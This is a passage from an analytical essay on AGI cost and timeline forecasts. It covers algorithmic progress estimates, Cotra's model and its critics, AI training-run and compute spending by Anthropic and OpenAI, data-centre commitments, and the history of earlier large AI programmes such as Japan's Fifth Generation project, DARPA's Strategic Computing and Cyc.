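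Two changes mattered much more, and their benefits grew with the size of the training run. One was the switch from LSTMs, which process text one word at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Transformers were 8 times as efficient as LSTMs at reaching a fairly poor level of prediction, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a better one. The other was dividing the computing budget better between a larger model and more text. Extrapolated to the large runs of 2023, all the improvements together give a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency, or 2.1-fold a year. The two changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. In a very small run, of 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

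The extrapolation is long, starting from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. It also stops in 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length before answering. But if it is even roughly right, algorithmic progress depends on spending, whereas the formula treats the two as independent. If developers stopped making their training runs larger, much of the improvement in algorithms would stop too. They can't keep up the present pace of growth for long. MIT FutureTech calculates that at the recent growth rate, spending on training would exceed world output by 2040.

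The estimated rate of improvement also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers of the latest type seems to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but its rate of improvement is zero when compared with an ordinary transformer, because it is always twice as efficient.

| Estimate | Improvement per year | Reduction over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 1.3 times | 16-fold |
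| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7 times | 180-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, language models | 2.1 times | 1,700-fold |
| Epoch AI, as Alexander reports it | 3 times | 59,000-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 times | 60 million-fold |

### Why Cotra's date now looks late

By early 2026 most forecasts of AGI lay between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Alexander argues that Cotra had nearly everything right except algorithmic progress. AI improved mainly through larger training runs, as she expected, and her estimates of spending and chip prices were close. But algorithms improved by 200% a year rather than the 30% she had assumed. In Alexander's view, AlexNet was a misleading guide because it was an easy target and researchers had already made most of the possible reductions in the computing it needed.

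A rough calculation supports this. Cotra's rates for spending, chips and algorithms multiply to growth of about 2.5 times a year in effective compute. Alexander estimates that AI needed about twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than it had in 2020. At 2.5 times a year, that takes until 2051, almost exactly Cotra's median. The close match is partly luck, because her model also had a faster start and several ceilings. Changing only the algorithmic rate, to a tripling each year, brings the date forward to 2036. Using Epoch AI's higher figure for the growth of physical computing as well brings it to 2032. In 2025, John Crox made the same kind of correction to Davidson's successor to Cotra's model, and its date moved from the 2040s to 2030.

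The choice of anchor has attracted much argument, but it affects the date less than the correction to the rate of algorithmic progress, which moves it by 15 years. Going from the short-horizon anchor to the long-horizon one multiplies the computing requirement by 100,000 but delays the date by only 13 years at Cotra's growth rate.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had earlier noticed a related weakness. Cotra gave a range for the amount of computation needed but single values for the rates at which chips and algorithms improve, which made her final distribution too narrow. This partly explains why she gave only about an 8% chance to dates before 2030.

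Yudkowsky criticized both Cotra's report and Moravec's book. He expected AGI sooner, because researchers who faced a thirty-year wait would look for a better method and probably find one. Alexander agrees with the conclusion but says no new method was necessary, because the existing one produced results early.

A critic of Alexander replied in February 2026 that this is too lenient on Cotra. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of two or so, since errors in different directions partly cancel. Five such guesses will typically give an answer within a factor of five. The method fails when the forecaster has no idea what one of the inputs should be. The critic also rejected Alexander's point that the extreme anchors hardly matter because they cancel out, arguing that if a method produces an estimate based on nematodes, that is a reason to distrust its other estimates.

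The critic and Alexander also disagree about reasoning models, which spend more computation on each answer. The critic sees them as the kind of shift Yudkowsky predicted, because GPT-5 improved greatly on GPT-4 with less than ten times the training computation, while earlier generations had needed a hundredfold increase. Alexander considers the change too small to overturn the method. Ho and colleagues found that frontier progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, some months before reasoning models became common. However, their detection method also found a change in 38% of simulations that contained none.

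The critic has the stronger argument, at least about forecasting. If "algorithmic progress" includes every discovery that gets more ability out of the same computation, then no discovery can count against the framework, but nobody can measure the rate of progress until afterwards. Cotra's model gives a date close to current forecasts only after someone puts in a number that she could not have known in 2020. AGI had not yet arrived, so Alexander could only compare an old prediction with newer ones, not with the actual date.

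### Multiplying ten probabilities

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that can learn nearly all valuable tasks quickly and do them at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set the limit at $25 an hour and required the systems to be in use on a large scale by 2043. They listed ten things that would all have to happen and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

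| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
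| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%. The paper acknowledges that multiplying so many is almost bound to give a low answer. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and even ten at 90% give 35%. For an even chance overall, each step would have to be 93% likely. Few people would call any single uncertain event that likely, so a long enough list can make almost anything look improbable.

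That is not a flaw if the steps are necessary and the probabilities are conditional. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders identify two ways it could go wrong. Other routes to the goal might avoid one of the steps, or the two might have judged each step on its own, without fully imagining a world in which the earlier ones had succeeded. They believe they avoided both mistakes. For instance, they chose general steps, and they raised their estimate of the risk of war because a country that fell behind in AGI might lash out.

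The fifth step suggests that they didn't entirely succeed. They say that making enough chips would be easy if AGI needs only 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needs a billion. But the third step already assumes that an AGI runs for less than $25 an hour. In most futures where that happens, an AGI needs little computation, and so few wafers. Given the third step, the chance of the fifth should probably be well above 46%. Raising it to 90% would double the final answer to 0.8%.

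The 16% for running costs is the lowest probability on the list. It rests on the paper's high estimate of the brain's speed, which makes today's hardware about 100,000 times too expensive. The paper predicts at most a hundredfold improvement within 15 years, so an AGI would have to use about a thousand times less computation than a brain. Under Mahoney's estimate, matching a brain on existing chips would already cost close to $25 an hour. But making this step certain would raise the combined probability only to 2.5%. To get near the contest judges' range, a critic has to dispute several steps at once, most plausibly by arguing that they share a cause. For example, AI that was good at research could help with algorithms, chips and robots together.

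### A correct sum at old prices

In *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, Liu (2024) gives a full derivation of the cost of a scaled-up version of GPT-4 able to write convincing scientific papers. The result is $2 × 10^16 ($20 quadrillion), which is twenty times Mahoney's figure and about 200 years of world output. Liu builds on a method that Barnett and Besiroglu published at Epoch AI in 2023.

Imagine a judge who reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and keeps a running estimate of the odds that a machine wrote it. The judge decides once the odds reach ten to one. The better the model predicts human text, the less each token gives away. If L is the model's average prediction error per token, and L∞ is the error that would remain for a perfect imitator, the model survives for about

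tokens = s × ln 10 ÷ (L − L∞)

where s allows for a human judge being slower than an ideal one. Liu puts s at about ten, partly on the evidence of an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and guessed whether the other side was a bot.

A scaling law by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) connects the error to the number of training operations, C:

L − L∞ = 1070 ÷ C^0.154

By this law, a hundred times more computation only doubles the length of text that a model can get away with. GPT-4, at 2 × 10^25 operations, should last about 150 words. A scientific paper of 4,000 words is 27 times longer, and so takes two billion times the computation. Liu assumes that GPT-4 cost $10 million, and two billion times that is $20 quadrillion. (The assumption is probably low, since the same run would cost $21 million even at MIT FutureTech's 2026 rate.)

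The cost estimate is extremely sensitive to the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 instead of 0.154, using different data and a different way of dividing text into tokens. Using their exponent while keeping GPT-4 at 150 words makes the estimated cost about a million times higher. Shortening the paper to 1,000 words, however, lowers Liu's estimate to about $2 trillion. A machine can do useful science even if its papers can be distinguished from a person's.

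Liu used the sum to argue that the first AGI would not simply be a larger GPT and would need something more, such as better data or a better design. Liu did not offer it as the price of AGI, but did estimate that the project would take 110 years, until 2133, even if the world spent half its output on it. The estimate assumes that the economy grows by 2% a year and that computing never gets cheaper.

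One reader objected that nobody would have to use 2024 hardware to build the system. If chips and algorithms both improve at Cotra's rates, the estimated cost falls from $20 quadrillion to $78 trillion after ten years. If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead, it falls to $21 million. The reader is right that the cost will fall, but the two rates of algorithmic improvement give estimates nearly four million times apart.

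MIT FutureTech did the same kind of calculation for an existing model, Claude Opus, which took around 10^26 operations to train. The fastest programmable machine in 1946 was ENIAC, an American army computer that managed about 500 operations a second. A single ENIAC would have needed six quadrillion years to train Claude Opus. MIT FutureTech estimates that training it on ENIACs would have cost $9 billion trillion in today's money, or 70 million times current world output, based on the machine's building cost, electricity and nine-year working life.

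The computing would have cost $12 billion on Titan, the largest supercomputer of 2012, and costs about $105 million in 2026. The price fell by a factor of about 750 billion from 1946 to 2012, and by a factor of 114 from 2012 to 2026. The totals for all three years leave out the cost of finding the algorithms and collecting the text.

An engineer in 1946 who knew the right number of operations could have calculated the first total correctly for that year, but it would not have shown what anyone would eventually pay. Mahoney's quadrillion is mostly a price for people's time, which doesn't get cheaper as computing does. But it also assumes a fixed method, and a different method could reduce the hours of dictation as sharply as the price of computing fell.

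## What AI has cost so far and whether building plans are met

Nobody has bought a general AI system, so nobody knows its price from experience. But companies have paid for many large training runs and are now paying for the buildings, chips and power to do much more. We can check some forecasts against this spending.

### Pricing a training run

A company that owns its computers buys the chips, spends a few months training a model on them and then uses them for other work. It gets no bill for the training run alone, so someone has to decide the run's amortised cost, which is the share of the chips' purchase price charged to it.

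Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, start from the price of the chip. The rest of the server adds about 64% to it, and the equipment connecting the servers adds another 23%, so a $20,000 chip costs about $40,000 by the time it is ready to use. It then loses about 28% of its value each year, because newer chips do more work for the same money. For a run much shorter than a year,

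amortised cost = value at the start × (hours of use ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly loss of value as a continuous rate. A new $40,000 chip that trains a model for 100 days loses about $3,500, and that amount goes on the model's bill. Electricity comes on top, with an allowance for cooling.

On average, chips made up 44% of the cost of a final training run, the rest of the servers 29%, the connections between servers 17% and energy 9%. Electricity is therefore a small part of the cost, even though supplying enough of it for AI is a serious problem.

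A simpler method multiplies the hours of chip use by the price of renting a chip, and gives totals about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues prefer their own method for large models, whose developers usually own their chips or have private rental deals.

Neither method covers failed experiments or the people who run them. Cottier and colleagues added both for four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. They assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the computation of its final training run. Staff costs, including company shares given as pay, then made up between 29% and 49% of the total cost.

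The staff figures are the weakest part of the work. Cottier and colleagues had to guess from each model's list of contributors how many people worked on it and how much of their time it took. Google's Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, but it also had 941 listed contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4.

GPT-4 therefore has several prices, all of them reasonable answers to the question of what it cost:

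| What the price covers | Cost of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Final run, with amortised hardware and energy | $40 million |
| Amortised hardware for the final run and all experiments | $90 million |
| The same, plus staff and energy | roughly $140 million to $190 million |
| Buying the hardware outright | $800 million |

The third price is inferred from hardware's share of the total, which was 47% to 64% across the four models. None of the prices includes the cost of acquiring data or of the building that houses the computers.

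The purchase price of the hardware matters most to a company that wants to enter the business, because it must have $800 million before it can train a model whose amortised cost is $40 million. The amortised cost is better for comparing models. People who quote "the cost of GPT-4" rarely say which figure they mean, though the highest is twenty times the lowest.

### The billion-dollar run

Cottier and colleagues applied their method to 41 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The amortised cost of such models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Costs based on rental prices grew at nearly the same rate, by a factor of 2.5 a year. Leaving out models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost is a guess because Google doesn't sell them, raised the growth factor to about three.

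One projection starts from GPT-4's cost of $40 million in March 2023 and estimates that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The confidence interval for the growth rate gives a range of about $560 million to $2.3 billion.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expected costs to rise even faster. Cottier and colleagues quote his April 2024 prediction that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year and up to $10 billion within the following two years.

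The first evidence against this came from Anthropic. In early 2025 the company told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of its best models at the time, had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. The trend put the most expensive model of early 2025 at about $230 million. Anthropic also said its future models would be much bigger. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Mollick's note on his blog.

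Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). Most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable available. Outside estimates had typically been too high. At MIT FutureTech's price of $105 million per 10^26 operations, the computing for each model under that limit cost less than $105 million, compared with a trend of about $700 million for the middle of 2026.

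Kaplan was replying to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which had proposed using prediction error on text to decide when developers should slow down. Mahoney's compression benchmark measures nearly the same thing. A model's error on text reflects only the first stage of its training, called pretraining, and not the later stage in which it learns by trial and error to solve problems and write code. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the operation counts include both stages. So leaving out the newer, faster-growing kind of training does not explain the low counts.

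Anthropic has commercial reasons to seem efficient, but it also had reasons not to publish its computing figures. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them would help competitors. McCandlish also wanted regulation of large developers to begin at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, which would cover more of Anthropic's own models. This makes it unlikely that the company was understating its computing to avoid regulation.

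The statement covers only "most" models, so a few could still be expensive. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, might well have used more than 10^26 operations. At MIT FutureTech's price, a run would need about 10^27 operations to cost $1 billion. Cottier and colleagues could still be right about the most expensive model. But they chose models by size, in a period when the largest models were usually the best, and by 2026 a developer could lead the field with a run that cost much less than the trend predicted.

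### Where the rest of the money goes

Anthropic's spending on computing has grown faster than Cottier's trend, but its training runs have not. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has tripled each year.

The best source on what AI has cost so far is the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports from the prospectus that computing was the company's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter against revenue of $11.6 billion. According to the research firm Sacra, spending on computing and infrastructure rose to $9.9 billion in the third quarter, three times what Anthropic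 had spent in the first.

The prospectus also breaks down Anthropic's spending on computing, which was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third went to running Claude for customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

"Most" means at least $4.45 billion in six months. That would pay for more than forty final runs of the size Kaplan describes as typical, which cost less than $105 million each. Cottier and colleagues assumed that experiments take at most three times as much computation as the final run. Even at that maximum, Anthropic would have had to develop more than ten such models in six months to spend that much. Either a few of its runs were far larger than the rest, or experiments now take a much larger share of the computation than they did for GPT-4.

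Experiments probably explain much of it. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You says that the companies use a lot of computing power to find out which training methods work best. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that a developer wants to be sure of its method before committing to a long and expensive run. The article cites Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as an example of what can happen otherwise. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model but was not clearly better than smaller rivals.

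The cost of the final training run is a poor measure of what AI progress costs. Developers also pay for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and a calculation that multiplies operations by the price of a chip leaves those out. A competitor who learns the method can repeat the run without paying for the experiments.

OpenAI's accounts are less detailed. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the journalist Ed Zitron obtained audited 2025 figures showing revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing.

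OpenAI's whole cost for 2025 is about one thirty-thousandth of Mahoney's quadrillion-dollar figure. This gap doesn't refute Mahoney, because the developers have so far paid for something much closer to Goertzel's kind of project, although at more than a thousand times his budget.

### The forecast for GPT-6

In February 2024 Scott Alexander forecast the training costs of future GPT models on the blog Astral Codex Ten, and we can now partly test his forecast. GPT-2 had cost $40,000 to train, GPT-3 $4 million and GPT-4 $100 million, and an "extremely unreliable" estimate for GPT-5 was $2.5 billion. These figures rise 25 to 100 times from each model to the next. Taking 30 times as typical, Alexander projected $75 billion for GPT-6 and $2 trillion for GPT-7.

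OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026. It has not said what they cost, but its accounts give a rough upper limit. If it paid Microsoft about $16 billion in 2025 and its spending on computing then tripled, it would have spent about $50 billion in 2026. That would have to cover all training, every experiment and every answer to a ChatGPT user. The payments to Microsoft include a share of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI has other suppliers, so the limit could be much too high or much too low. Still, a single $75 billion training run would be very hard to fit within it.

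The forecast was already wrong about the previous model, GPT-5, which took less than ten times the training computation of GPT-4. That much computation would cost about $200 million at 2026 prices, less than a tenth of the forecast $2.5 billion.

Alexander anticipated that OpenAI might give the name GPT-6 to a model that was not a full generation ahead. He asked readers to treat his numbers as prices for models of a certain size, whatever their names. On that reading, it is not clear that anyone has built his GPT-6, so its cost is still unknown.

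We can at least estimate the cost of a training run two generations beyond GPT-4. Alexander estimated that GPT-4 took 10^25 operations to train. If each generation takes 30 times as many as the last, the run would take 9 × 10^27, which is 90 times the 10^26 that most Claude models of 2026 stayed under. The table compares his forecast for such a run with a calculation from 2026 figures, which uses MIT FutureTech's price and chip speed and Alexander's assumption that the run lasts six months.

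| | Alexander's forecast, 2024 | Calculated for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the final run | $75 billion | $9 billion |
| Share of the world's computing | about 10% | about 7% |
| Power needed | 10 gigawatts | about 2 gigawatts |

The second row relies on Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which estimates that the world's AI computing power in May 2026 was equivalent to about 20 million H100 chips. The run would need 1.4 million H100s. The last row assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

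Alexander's estimate of the share of computing was very good, although he counted all the world's computers and Epoch AI counts only AI chips. His price was about eight times too high, mainly because he multiplied the cost of GPT-4 by a constant factor and didn't separately account for cheaper chips. The $9 billion is also a calculation, and renting 1.4 million chips at once would probably push up the price.

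Developers turned out not to need what he had forecast they would build. He expected better algorithms to give a tenfold gain every five years, and reduced his estimates only "by a little" to account for it. By 2026 developers were getting large improvements from training runs at most a few times bigger than GPT-4's.

Lack of money was not the reason. Alexander thought OpenAI could not afford $75 billion for GPT-6 and that Google or Microsoft would have to commit perhaps half their resources. But by October 2026 Anthropic alone had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It could have paid cash for Alexander's GPT-6 but chose to spend its money on other things.

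### Announcements, contracts and working sites

We can't tell much from the price of a training run about whether the world can build enough computers to replace its workers, so we have to look at construction. The headline numbers there are much larger, and they may refer to announcements, contracts or working sites. An announcement describes what a company would like to build. A contract obliges somebody to pay, sometimes only if somebody else delivers. A working site has chips and enough power to run them.

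The $7 trillion plan remained a proposal. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was seeking between $5 trillion and $7 trillion for chip factories, power and data centres. Alexander thought Altman wanted to build everything in one centralised programme before the next large model needed it. He doubted that Altman would get the money, and thought that if he didn't, ordinary investment would fund the same construction piece by piece over several decades.

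Altman didn't get the money, and the piecemeal version followed, though faster than Alexander expected. Less than three years later, the Guardian estimates the datacentre spending now under way at $2.9 trillion, already two fifths of the upper figure. That spending is spread across many companies with separate plans.

Stargate was a more definite proposal. In January 2025 OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced that they would invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. The target was 10 gigawatts, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. In September 2025 the partners named five more sites. They said that these, the first site at Abilene in Texas and some related projects came to nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over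 the next three years.

At that point, only part of the Abilene site was working. Builders had started there in mid-2024, before Stargate had a name, so the programme's first success was a project it had taken over. Large announcements often include projects already under way, which isn't dishonest but makes early progress look faster than it was. Getting part of Abilene working took over a year, but only eight months of that came after the announcement.

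OpenAI's commitments soon outgrew Stargate. In autumn 2025 Altman said the company had committed to about $1.4 trillion over eight years, for about 30 gigawatts. Three contracts accounted for $588 billion of this: $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $38 billion with Amazon. Other parts were much less firm. The chip maker Nvidia had signed a non-binding letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed its chips, but in February 2026 it agreed to invest $30 billion instead. That month, OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030, far less than Altman's $1.4 trillion, though over a shorter period.

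According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the leading AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing in May 2026, or less than the equivalent of 10 million H100s. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that is at most 14 gigawatts, and probably less because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI used only part of that, so well under half of its 30 gigawatts could have been running.

Anthropic's obligations are nearly all contracts, which makes them easier to judge. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) takes its $900.9 billion total from an amended prospectus. Forlini's figure of $542 billion to $567 billion comes from the first version and covers only purchases of computing, not the leases on data centres that other companies will set up for Anthropic. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the two headlines would think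 the company's plans had grown by more than half in three weeks.

Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion is due in the year from October 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. The first year's payments are 1.8 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter spending, so the contracts are based on the assumption that it will keep growing quickly.

| Plan | Amount | Period | Money behind it | Known to be running |
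|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's chip and power plan (February 2024) | $5–7 trillion | none given | none as a single programme | nothing |
| Stargate (January 2025) | $500 billion, 10 gigawatts | to early 2029 | over $400 billion planned by September 2025 | part of Abilene by September 2025 |
| OpenAI's commitments (autumn 2025) | $1.4 trillion, 30 gigawatts | about eight years | $588 billion in three contracts | less than 14 gigawatts in May 2026, for all leading developers together |
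| Anthropic's commitments (November 2026) | $900.9 billion | to 2045 | contracts and leases | computing worth about $39 billion a year, third quarter of 2026 |

Adding these amounts together could count the same data centre several times. Oracle's contract with OpenAI is also included in both Stargate and the $1.4 trillion. Including Oracle's own spending on the buildings and chips for that contract would count the same data centres a fourth time.

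### What the largest companies spend

Capital expenditure avoids most of this double counting because it is what a company has spent on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. Four American companies account for much of the world's AI construction. The figures below come from their reports to investors, and the plans date from the start of 2026.

| Company | 2025 | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
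| Amazon | $130 billion | about $200 billion |
| Microsoft | $118 billion | about $150 billion, at the rate of late 2025 |
| Alphabet (Google) | $91 billion | $175–185 billion |
| Meta | $72 billion | $115–135 billion |
| Total | $411 billion | $640–670 billion |

Microsoft plans by financial years that end in June, so its figure for 2026 is four times its spending in the last quarter of 2025. The totals include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

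These companies pay for most of their construction out of profits from other businesses, so their plans are more believable than those of a company that must first raise the money. Their spending had also been rising each year. Even so, $650 billion a year is about 0.5% of world output. Mahoney's quadrillion dollars, spread over three decades, would require fifty times as much every year. If the four companies kept raising their spending by 60% a year, they would reach that level in the ninth year, but they would then be spending more than a quarter of today's world output.

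### Why sites open late

Power has been the most visible problem. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips in storage because it lacked finished buildings with enough power to run them. Storing chips is expensive because, at the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues use, a chip loses more than a quarter of its value in its first year, even if it is unused.

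CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, had a similar problem in the same month. It cut its planned capital expenditure for 2025 from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion because a builder was late in finishing a data centre. CoreWeave still had its customers and expected to spend the money later. A fall in spending can therefore reflect a delay without any saving.

Local opposition has stopped some projects. Data Center Watch, a research group that follows these disputes, counted $18 billion of American projects that opponents blocked between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $46 billion that they delayed. The project values are the developers' own figures, and many of the projects might never have gone ahead anyway. The $64 billion total is also a small part of what companies were planning.

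Shortages of computing also raise its price. Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its spending on computing in the second quarter of 2026 but only 1.72 times in the third. The company attributed the drop mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing bought at higher prices, according to Sacra. That was half of its computing bill for the quarter. Forecasts that assume a steadily falling price per operation don't account for how the price a developer pays depends on how many others want the same chips that month.

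Finance could become a tighter limit than any of these. Anthropic's suppliers are already helping it to buy from them. Forlini lists up to $42 billion of potential financing from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) describes one of these arrangements. If demand for AI fell, some chip sellers would lose money on their loans as well as sales.

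Anthropic has to sign contracts years before it knows what its revenue will be, and some require it to pay even for computing it doesn't use. Amodei has said that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile, slower than in about nine of every ten futures it considers likely. That is more cautious than the size of the contracts suggests, but how cautious it is depends on how well Anthropic can judge the range of its possible growth.

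Construction can also go very quickly. In 2024 xAI set up 100,000 H100s in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days, by its own account. It avoided the wait for a grid connection by bringing in gas turbines on trailers, which led to a long dispute with local residents over pollution and permits. The chips were ready to buy, and other companies mostly wait for power and permission to use it. Those waits depend on utilities and local governments, so a company can't shorten them much by spending more on chips.

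## What happened to earlier large AI programmes

People have built data centres before, and it is clear when one is finished. But a general AI system also needs research, and nobody can specify a discovery in advance. Governments and companies have funded several large AI programmes since 1982. Most started with a goal, a deadline and a budget, so we can compare their plans with their results.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

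In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a computer that would reason from stored knowledge. The ministry and the country's computer manufacturers set up an institute called ICOT to do the work. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* names logic programming as the core of the design. In logic programming, a programmer writes facts and rules, and the machine works out what follows from them. Many processors would do this in parallel, and a prototype was due by the end of the project.

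The Fifth Generation Computer project had no fixed total budget, so it could not go over one. ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project* describes three stages, with funding for each dependent on what the researchers had achieved so far. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total at ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. The dollar figure uses a rate of 130 yen to the dollar, close to the rate when the project ended. At the 1982 rate of about 250, the total would be about $217 million.

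The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel visited Japan in June 1992 to judge the results. His *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) describes parallel machines that met their target of 100 million logical inferences (single steps of reasoning) a second. They ran an operating system of about 133,000 lines, written in the project's own logic language.

Bibel pointed out that the verdict depends on who is judging. An accountant would check the project against its 1981 plan, and Bibel felt that it had met all its core targets and dropped some minor ones. An economist would have to call it a "total failure" so far, since its economic impact was "probably close to zero". Bibel preferred to judge the project by what it had changed in science, and on that basis he called it an outstanding success. He admitted that he might be biased, because he had known the project's leaders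 since 1979 and shared their belief in logic.

He also gave two reasons why so few people outside the project were using its results. The institute had to finish the machines and basic software before anyone could write impressive applications, so the applications came very late. And while engineers spend years designing a specialised computer, ordinary computers get faster, which can cancel out its advantage. Bibel expected specialised logic machines to outperform ordinary computers eventually, and thought that betting everything on logic had been "a real bargain".

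More than thirty years later, that bet has clearly failed. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. But they run on chips that do many calculations in parallel, so half of the project's design was right.

The project also trained hundreds of researchers, whom Japanese companies lent to ICOT and then took back. Fear of the project led other countries to start their own programmes. Bibel lists among them Britain's Alvey programme and MCC, a research consortium in Texas where the Cyc project began.

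### Strategic Computing

The American government responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, ran from 1983 to 1993. DARPA planned to spend $600 million in the first five years, and the programme cost about $1 billion over the decade.

The planners of DARPA's Strategic Computing programme wanted better chips, parallel computers and AI software that the armed forces could use for many purposes. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, doubted he could persuade Congress to fund that. As the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains, Cooper believed that a "technology base" meant little to people outside computing, and that DARPA had to promise particular military uses by particular dates. The programme therefore took on three applications: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an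 electronic assistant for Air Force fighter pilots, and a system to help Navy commanders manage a battle.

The vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at walking pace in 1985. It went faster in later tests but never came close to scouting a battlefield alone. The pilot's assistant didn't go into service either. The Navy work got furthest, producing planning programs for the Pacific Fleet.

Much of the trouble came from the schedule. The three applications were supposed to use new computers and a general-purpose expert system, a program that reasons from rules supplied by human specialists, but other contractors were still developing both. The vehicle's builders also had to prepare for public demonstrations, so they had to use whatever would work on the day. *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman's (2002) history of the programme, has sections titled "The Failure to Connect" and "The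 Tyranny of the Demonstration". Another difficulty was turnover in DARPA's leadership, with the book's list of key staff showing seven directors during the programme, including one acting director.

There is no agreed verdict on the programme. DARPA commissioned the history but withdrew its support before it was finished. The agency's computing chief at the time reasoned that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one against it. Roland and Shiman found that even veterans of the programme disagreed about what its goals had been, although most believed it had made a historic contribution to computing.

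They had some grounds for thinking so. The programme paid for early parallel computers and supported a service that let university researchers get their chip designs manufactured. DARPA later claimed that one planning tool, used to organise military transport in the 1991 Gulf War, had saved enough to repay thirty years of the agency's spending on AI. That claim is hard to check, and DARPA had a strong incentive to make it. Even if it is true, a transport planning tool was not among the things promised to Congress in 1983.

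### Cyc

Cyc, Mahoney's example of hand-coding, began at MCC in 1984. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, thought that AI programs failed because they lacked common sense, so his staff would write it down one fact at a time in a logical language. MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* gives the example that parents are older than their children. Lenat described this work as priming a "knowledge pump". According to Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), the plan was that once the system knew enough, it would start to learn by reading ordinary text and eventually carry out scientific experiments on its own.

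Lenat estimated the size of the job in 1986. Every account of his estimate gives 250,000 rules, but the accounts differ on the labour required. The IT History Society gives 350 person-years, while another account gives at least 1,000 and probably twice that.

| | Rules or assertions | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Lenat's estimate, 1986 | 250,000 | 350, or 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Reached by 1995 | about 1 million | about 100 |
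| Final total | about 30 million | about 2,000 |

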